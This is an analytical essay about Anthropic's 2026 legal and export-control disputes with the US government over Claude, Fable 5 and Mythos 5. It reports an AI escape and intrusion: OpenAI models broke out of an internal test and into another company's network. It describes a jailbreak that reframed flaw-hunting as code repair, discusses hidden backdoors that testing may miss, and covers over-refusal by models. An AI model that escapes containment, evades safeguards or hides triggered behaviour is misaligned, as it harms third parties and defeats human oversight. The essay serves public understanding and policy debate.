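Anthropic's case was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

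A perfect technical fix would affect the two limits differently. If Claude could pick out targets as reliably as Anthropic wanted, the company's main stated objection to autonomous weapons would largely disappear. A better Claude would make the surveillance problem worse, however, because it could assemble a fuller picture of more people. Engineers might stop the model from collecting too much by accident, but they could not update the law. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so even its argument about weapons was not only about error rates.

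Tests could have helped with the weapons question. The department could have measured how often Claude misidentified targets compared with trained soldiers. Someone would still have had to decide which error rate was low enough, and each side thought that decision was its own.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But he said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

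People can raise this objection without thinking Anthropic acted in bad faith. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military operations, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. A company that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgment for theirs, and voters can't remove its executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

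The department's best evidence of a veto was a meeting on December 4, 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, but an officer in the middle of an operation might see little difference between that offer and a veto.

Anthropic could reply that nobody had to buy Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided against Anthropic. If the department objected only to the terms, it could have ended the contract.

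### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

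One threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. These positions are less inconsistent than Lin thought, because a military that depends heavily on a product has more to fear from its supplier. Neither threat was about a defect in Claude. Anthropic's head of policy, who was present, testified that Hegseth did not mention the models being unsafe or insecure, and the government did not dispute her account.

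Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the department to designate it a security risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this last order.

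The formal reasons came afterward. Michael dated his risk memorandum March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. The department relied on two statutes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), its letters covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

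That email is difficult to explain if Michael feared sabotage. The government later told the court that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", in which case the contract he was trying to close would not have protected the department. Michael might have thought that a signed contract would remove the danger. If he was right, the risk was mainly that Anthropic would not sign it.

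### The Michael memorandum and the missing switch

In a four-page memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if it felt somebody had crossed its "redlines". He argued that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that the model might also "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

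He then explained how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role in operations, and used the talks for public relations. It had also become "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned how the military used its technology. These were all things Anthropic's people had said or asked for, and none changed the software.

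Engineers could check Michael's claims about the software, and the claims turned out to be wrong. A deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic can't access the department's systems to alter the model or shut it down, and can't update it like ordinary software. To change the model, the company has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

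The government's description of the danger changed as the case went on. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might poison a future model by training it to misbehave in a way that testers would miss.

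That is a real technical problem. If the department runs 10,000 varied prompts through a new model and sees no misbehavior, it can be about 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. But a behavior triggered only by a particular place name might never come up in the test, so passing it can't prove that the model has no hidden behavior.

The same limit applies to every vendor's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" AI. In Lin's reading, that left the department's distrust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart.

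A military can reasonably insist on suppliers it trusts, and no test of a model can measure that trust. But the government had little evidence for distrusting Anthropic. It cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusals were probably false positives. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice.

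In the other, more sensitive episode, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Before the designation, however, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. An official might fairly wonder what a company with such scruples would do in its next model, but the executive had asked a question, which is very different from sabotage.

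### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, the sole power to review designations under one of the two statutes. The company filed both cases on March 9. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, on September 25.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
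|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, enacted in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "manipulate" it |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None after deployment, and the department tests each new model | It shapes each new model in training |
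| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about hidden acts such as hacking, not open disagreement over contract terms. On her reading, a vendor doesn't become an adversary of the United States by being stubborn in a negotiation. She added that many suppliers of defense software could slip something harmful into an update, so that possibility could not justify singling out one.

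She also found that the department had skipped the statute's safeguards. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated that conclusion, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The department instead used one from Michael, who said that a reorganization had given his office this task for AI. Michael was also negotiating the contract at the time.

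Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She left the department free to lawfully end its contracts with the company and choose another supplier.

The other case is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, they held that a person can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 act without a bad motive. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

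Anthropic told the judges that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Lin had relied on the department's power to test new models and decide when to install them. The two courts therefore agreed on the main engineering fact, that Anthropic can influence future models but can't control installed ones, but they drew opposite legal conclusions, partly because they applied different definitions. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

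The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than take the less drastic option of a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors. This is a better argument than any in Michael's memorandum, because ending Anthropic's own contract would not by itself have removed Claude from other companies' products. Lin had answered the same point by noting that Michael never mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to deal with risky subcontractors.

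### How far does "manipulate" reach?

The majority's reading makes practical sense from a commander's point of view. If a system stops working during a battle, it hardly matters whether the vendor acted from conscience or malice. A law meant to protect military systems could reasonably cover both cases.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law more narrowly. The word "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Read that way, she argued, "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think the law was meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a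 national security threat too.

Her warning is persuasive because developers routinely train models to refuse certain requests, which affects what customers can do with the product. If motive is irrelevant, the definition could cover nearly all such training. The secretary would still have to find that the risk justified exclusion, but the definition would do little to restrain him.

Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It objected in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,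 2026).

### The contract or the criticism

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for criticizing it. A company that claims such retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

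Lin found that Anthropic met the test. Michael had listed the company's press statements among the reasons the risk had grown, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked its ideology. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and raised no supply chain concern. The punishment's breadth also counted against the government, because a ban covering agencies with no role in defense does little to protect a military system.

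The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety was protected speech, but found that this speech had not caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

Timing can't settle which court was right, because Anthropic's public statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a criticism. The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit is Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier, in which he told Anthropic that it could avoid designation by accepting the clause and did not ask it to stop talking to reporters. However, Amodei had already published an essay on the subject and given an interview to the *New York Times*, and newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks. The best evidence for Lin is Michael's own memorandum and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with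 Anthropic.

Both courts could be partly right because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act, while Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's post. Hegseth's threat of a designation may have been meant to get the clause, and he may then have made the punishment broader and more public because the company had embarrassed him. But the exclusions under the two statutes rested on the same memorandum, so the courts' findings about motive are hard to reconcile completely.

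The government's later conduct makes it harder to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Agencies don't usually look for weaknesses in critical systems with a tool from a company they expect to sabotage its products. This conduct doesn't flatly contradict the government's earlier position, because using a model to find software flaws is different from relying on it in combat.

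### Where the cases stand

Lin blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

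The designation under the 2018 act therefore remains in force, whatever happens to the one Lin vacated. The government appealed her preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The rehearing petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a prediction on.

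Employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic moral theologians all filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Only Thayer filed one supporting the government. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right on the law, but the filings show that people at rival companies also felt threatened. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

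### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and said that it had kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and that technical safeguards would help enforce them. The models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI would operate its own classifiers, and employees with security clearances would be involved.

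In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei told his staff that this "safety layer" was "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the business, but there is a good technical reason to doubt the layer. As with penetration testing, the text of a request often doesn't show whether the work is permitted. A request to match phone numbers with addresses and daily movements may look the same whether the people are foreign fighters or Americans, and whether or not a court has approved the search.

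A classifier that did work would raise the question of authority again. If it blocked legal uses, OpenAI would be automatically exercising the veto that Hegseth had rejected. If it blocked only illegal uses, it would be a useful second check on the department, but it would not preserve the kind of limit Anthropic wanted, because Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law permits too much.

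By its own description, OpenAI has more technical control over its models in military use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department still signed with OpenAI and designated Anthropic. This fits the D.C. Circuit's finding that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term drove its exclusion, but fits poorly with Michael's warnings about a vendor that could interfere during an operation. But OpenAI had agreed that the law would set the limits, so the department may have trusted it not to interfere with lawful operations.

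### The clause in NSPM-11

The objection to vendors' power became presidential policy in June 2026, the same month the government issued its export order against Claude Fable 5. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) contains a clause against vendors having the power to disable systems.

This demand is narrower than one for any lawful use, and much easier to test. Engineers can check whether a vendor has a connection to an installed model, who holds the credentials, and whether the model keeps running when the vendor's servers are unreachable. The demand is also sensible, because a military should not depend on a system that a company can switch off, whatever the company's reasons. On the evidence before Lin, the models Anthropic had already installed would pass such a test. A model that runs in the cloud behind the vendor's own classifiers would need closer inspection, because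 anyone who can tighten a classifier can stop some of the work without shutting anything down.

The test would not have ended the contract dispute, because a vendor with no switch can still refuse to sell its model for a particular purpose, as Anthropic did.

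## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5, June 2026 onward

NSPM-11 called for contracts that would stop any vendor from disabling an AI system US forces depended on. One week later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models for everyone. Claude Fable 5 was the public version, and Claude Mythos 5 was a less restricted version of the same model for vetted partners. Fable 5's extra safeguards kept the general public from using Mythos 5's abilities, so bypassing them could have been much more serious than bypassing an ordinary chatbot's safeguards.

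### From voluntary review to shutdown

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Developers would be able to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. Trump specified in the order that nothing in this part authorized a mandatory license for releasing a model.

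Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a report by Amazon researchers. They had found that if they presented the work as ordinary code repair, Fable 5 would identify software flaws it had refused to look for.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Dario Amodei to say a letter was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. News Times (2026), reposting Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic now needed a license to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both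 models for all users.

A US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* suggests that the shutdown was deliberate. In that account, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the models would have to come offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. A ban on foreigners makes more sense as the nearest legal tool for a shutdown than as a response to a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal.

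Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### A bypass that weaker models could match

Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It reported that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including Haiku 4.5, could write that code too.

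This is good evidence that the researchers obtained nothing unusual, but weaker evidence about what their technique could obtain. According to Luta Security, Katie Moussouris's company, the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. A test that a weak model can pass can't show how much further a strong one could go. A better test would check whether the technique lets Fable 5 find flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but did not describe such a test.

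Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

Anthropic also relied on a distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific task, so an attacker may need a new one for each stage of an attack. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behavior. Anthropic considered the Amazon finding less serious than either, because the task fell within the "safety margin" of requests that Fable 5 blocks even though they are probably harmless. It said that government, outside and company testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.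 The distinction is sound, and testers can measure how broadly a technique works by trying it on many prohibited tasks. But one report about one kind of task can't establish how narrow the technique is.

Moussouris read Amazon's paper and said it did not describe a bypass. She wrote that defenders depend on a model to repair faulty code, say what the repair is for, and produce tests that show whether it worked. In her view, Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at defense. She compared the order to the 2013 rule on intrusion software and joked about reviving the 1990s T-shirts labeled as munitions.

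Moussouris's argument is mainly about what a safeguard should block. The researchers did get around a refusal, since Fable 5 had refused one version of a request and carried out another, but she argued that the refusal was the mistake.

SC Media reported that Stamos organized an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in which more than 100 security specialists took a similar position. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They asked the government to lift the order and to base any future rules on scientific evaluations and a democratic process, with time for companies to fix problems. The signatories knew how defenders use these models but knew much less about the bypass itself, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert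 who had read the paper.

### Why officials were alarmed

Anthropic itself had given officials reasons to worry. It had refused to offer Mythos to the public, and it says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. That claim is hard to reconcile with the open letter's phrase "not uniquely good". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on June 10 Amodei published an essay calling Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat from advanced models and asking for mandatory testing by outsiders. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". But if officials believed the company, they had to take seriously a report that somebody had bypassed the safeguards within two days of release.

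The government also had a reason not to wait for complete tests. It could reverse a shutdown, as it did, but nobody could take back an attack method once a criminal had obtained it from Fable 5. However, the shutdown also took both models away from people who were repairing software.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, published the fullest statement of the government's case on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, so the government acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his argument that a bypass that lets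 someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Sacks was assuming the point in dispute, because Anthropic denied that the technique gave access to the dangerous abilities. He also based his account on conversations with people in and out of government.

Tests by government specialists would carry more weight. The official who described Lutnick's call to Axios also said that CAISI and the NSA had examined Anthropic's first changes and found them inadequate, which led to further fixes. These agencies know the subject and had less commercial interest in the answer than Anthropic did. But the claim comes from one anonymous official, and neither agency has published the standard the changes failed to meet.

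It is also unclear how much testing the government did before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Jassy called Bessent on a Thursday and the order arrived the next afternoon, so any tests of Amazon's finding between the call and the order must have been quick.

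### Accounts that conflict

Almost everyone who described the negotiations had a stake in them, and their accounts differ on basic facts.

| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Should Fable 5 have been on sale? | Anthropic knew that someone could jailbreak it and released it anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
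| Was Chinese access a reason? | Partly, according to a source who spoke to Semafor | The White House never raised it in talks about the jailbreak |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes | CAISI agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |

Some of these accounts could be true at the same time. CAISI may have thought that the safeguards were very strong in general but that the first fix was inadequate. Amodei may have said that the finding was not a real problem, and an official may have taken this as a refusal while Anthropic considered it a technical opinion.

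The administration's claim about what Anthropic knew is well supported. The company had said publicly that it expected people to find jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours. But if officials had approved the release, they had presumably accepted some of the risk of jailbreaks too.

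Concern about China would explain an order against foreigners better than the jailbreak does. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had withdrawn the access without any such threat.

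Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and it both ran the comparison with other models and chose Moussouris to read the paper. She has long experience in the field and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had nothing obvious to gain by attacking the department's order. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes its warning more credible. But it also sells access to Anthropic's models, and might have shared the blame if it had kept quiet about a dangerous flaw. Amazon declined to discuss what it told the government.

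### Talk of an "attitude fix"

Much of what officials told Axios had little to do with software. "They screwed us," one said, explaining that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic another chance. Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order, although the order's review framework was voluntary and agencies had not yet designed it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be an attitude fix, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

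An engineer can't adjust a classifier to meet that standard. Still, officials had a legitimate concern about how Anthropic behaved. The government can't test every model continuously, so it depends on developers to report problems and act on warnings. If a company dismisses a warning, officials have some reason to trust it less, even if the company was right about the flaw.

Axios also mentioned a much stricter option, making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic thinks no developer can do this at present, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Every model would break such a rule, so officials could withdraw any model they chose. But there is little evidence that the government insisted on it. Sacks asked for one jailbreak to be fixed, and officials eventually accepted a classifier that sometimes misses.

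The order came less than four months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", which raised the question of whether national security was the real motive. Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, publicly backed the order, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), but that shows only that she agreed with it.

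The denials that the order was meant to punish Anthropic are plausible. A different department issued it, a company friendly to Anthropic prompted it, and it ended after 18 days. Officials who wanted revenge could have dragged out the talks. The earlier fight may still have made some officials more willing to believe that Anthropic was being stubborn, but nobody has produced evidence of a plan to punish the company.

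### Is a conversation with a model an export?

The order also rested on an uncertain reading of the law. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

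To apply the order to foreigners inside the United States, the department needed a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. The rules don't treat even the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The department might respond that foreign laboratories copy models through distillation, which means asking them huge numbers of questions and training on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

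Testing the classifier could not settle whether the department had this power or how it should use it. Kessler said that such letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In 1999, judges raised a similar objection to officials' discretion over encryption licenses.

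Foreign governments noticed how little warning they had received. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Just Security contrasted the order, which made a vendor cut off US allies, with NSPM-11, in which Washington had insisted that no vendor be able to cut off the US government.

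### The new classifier

To end the dispute, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behavior in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and when it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%. Both figures measure performance against one known technique, so they are little evidence of how well the classifier would block an untried one.

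According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 can find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so someone who repeated the experiment might get the same result from another model. If Anthropic was right that the finding was commonplace, the new classifier did little to hinder attackers. It would have done more if officials were right that the technique could have led to Mythos 5's stronger abilities.

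After the repair, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published the success rate but not the increase in these false positives, which people need to know to judge whether the repair was worthwhile. If developers sent Fable 5 ten million coding requests a day, for example, and the classifier wrongly stopped one more in every thousand, they would lose its help 10,000 more times a day.

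Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the harm would fall on the organizations that most need help, since most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American companies to make their models overcautious to avoid similar orders. A letter from five senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), gives an example of such harm. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too much of the work. This is only one case, and the senators don't say whether the refusals were related to the Fable 5 order.

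Beyond the classifier, the settlement included promises by Anthropic to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, warn it promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described much of this as an expansion of work it had been doing with officials for nearly two years.

### Applying the four questions

If Fable 5's safeguards had worked as designed, Amazon would have had nothing to report and Lutnick would probably not have sent his letter. The perfect-fix question therefore supports the technical reading more here than in the Pentagon dispute. That support isn't conclusive, because the government soon claimed a say over a model that nobody had reported as jailbroken. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. *Trump administration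 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Even a developer with excellent safeguards would have had to wait until officials were satisfied.

The exemptions show that officials cared about who used the models as well as how well the safeguards worked. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Lutnick's June 26 letter allowed organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees to use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This was a reasonable way to help defenders quickly. But Anthropic had previously chosen its own partners, and Lutnick now reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

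Comparing Fable 5 with rival products gives mixed evidence about why officials issued the order. GPT-5.5 could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, and CyberScoop noted that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws, so the flaw in the report can't fully explain the order. Officials could reply that GPT-5.5 had nothing like Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. Their treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits that reply and counts against the idea that they were interested only in Anthropic. But they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, even though both companies had shown them their models in advance. The senators' letter also mentions no export controls after the OpenAI break-in, although that incident harmed another company. However, an order against foreign users would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened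 during OpenAI's own testing.

The remedies each side would accept also suggest that the dispute was partly technical and partly political. Sacks had said that a patch would be enough, and the controls ended soon after Anthropic supplied one that satisfied officials, which is how technical complaints usually end. But Lutnick's June 26 letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic itself said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether the state should have this power than about how it should use it. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, Anthropic had tried to keep limits that its customer rejected.

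### A scale for jailbreaks

When the order arrived, companies and officials had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one on June 30 and soon published an early draft, which it was writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate ordinary software flaws. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

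- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Testers add the scores to get a level from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, since every model Anthropic tried could produce the same results. Anthropic was therefore proposing a measure that supported its own side of the dispute, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

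Adding the scores is a value judgment. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability totals 6, as does one that scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. The first might give a few experts an extraordinary capability, while the second might give many amateurs a modest one. People could reasonably disagree about which is worse. Anthropic allows assessors to raise a level, but not lower it, when the total seems to understate the danger. This is a sensible precaution, but using it also depends on someone's judgment.

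The choice of baseline matters even more. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is the right way to measure added risk, but it also means that once one developer releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw for anybody, jailbreaks that unlock the same ability in other models count as less severe. The least cautious developer, which might be in China, would then set the baseline for all the others.

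CNAS proposed different criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it lasts through long automated tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can reproduce it. It also proposed that CAISI and the NSA repeat each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, so that companies would not be grading their own products. Neither proposal accounts for how a fix would affect legitimate users, so a high score would show that a jailbreak is dangerous but not that a stricter classifier is worth its false positives. Anthropic's draft also does not specify which level would justify a government in withdrawing a model, or who could appeal.

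A common scale could still have helped in June. A source quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* said the government might not have needed export controls if such a scale had existed. Lutnick and Amodei could at least have argued about a specific score and asked testers to check it.

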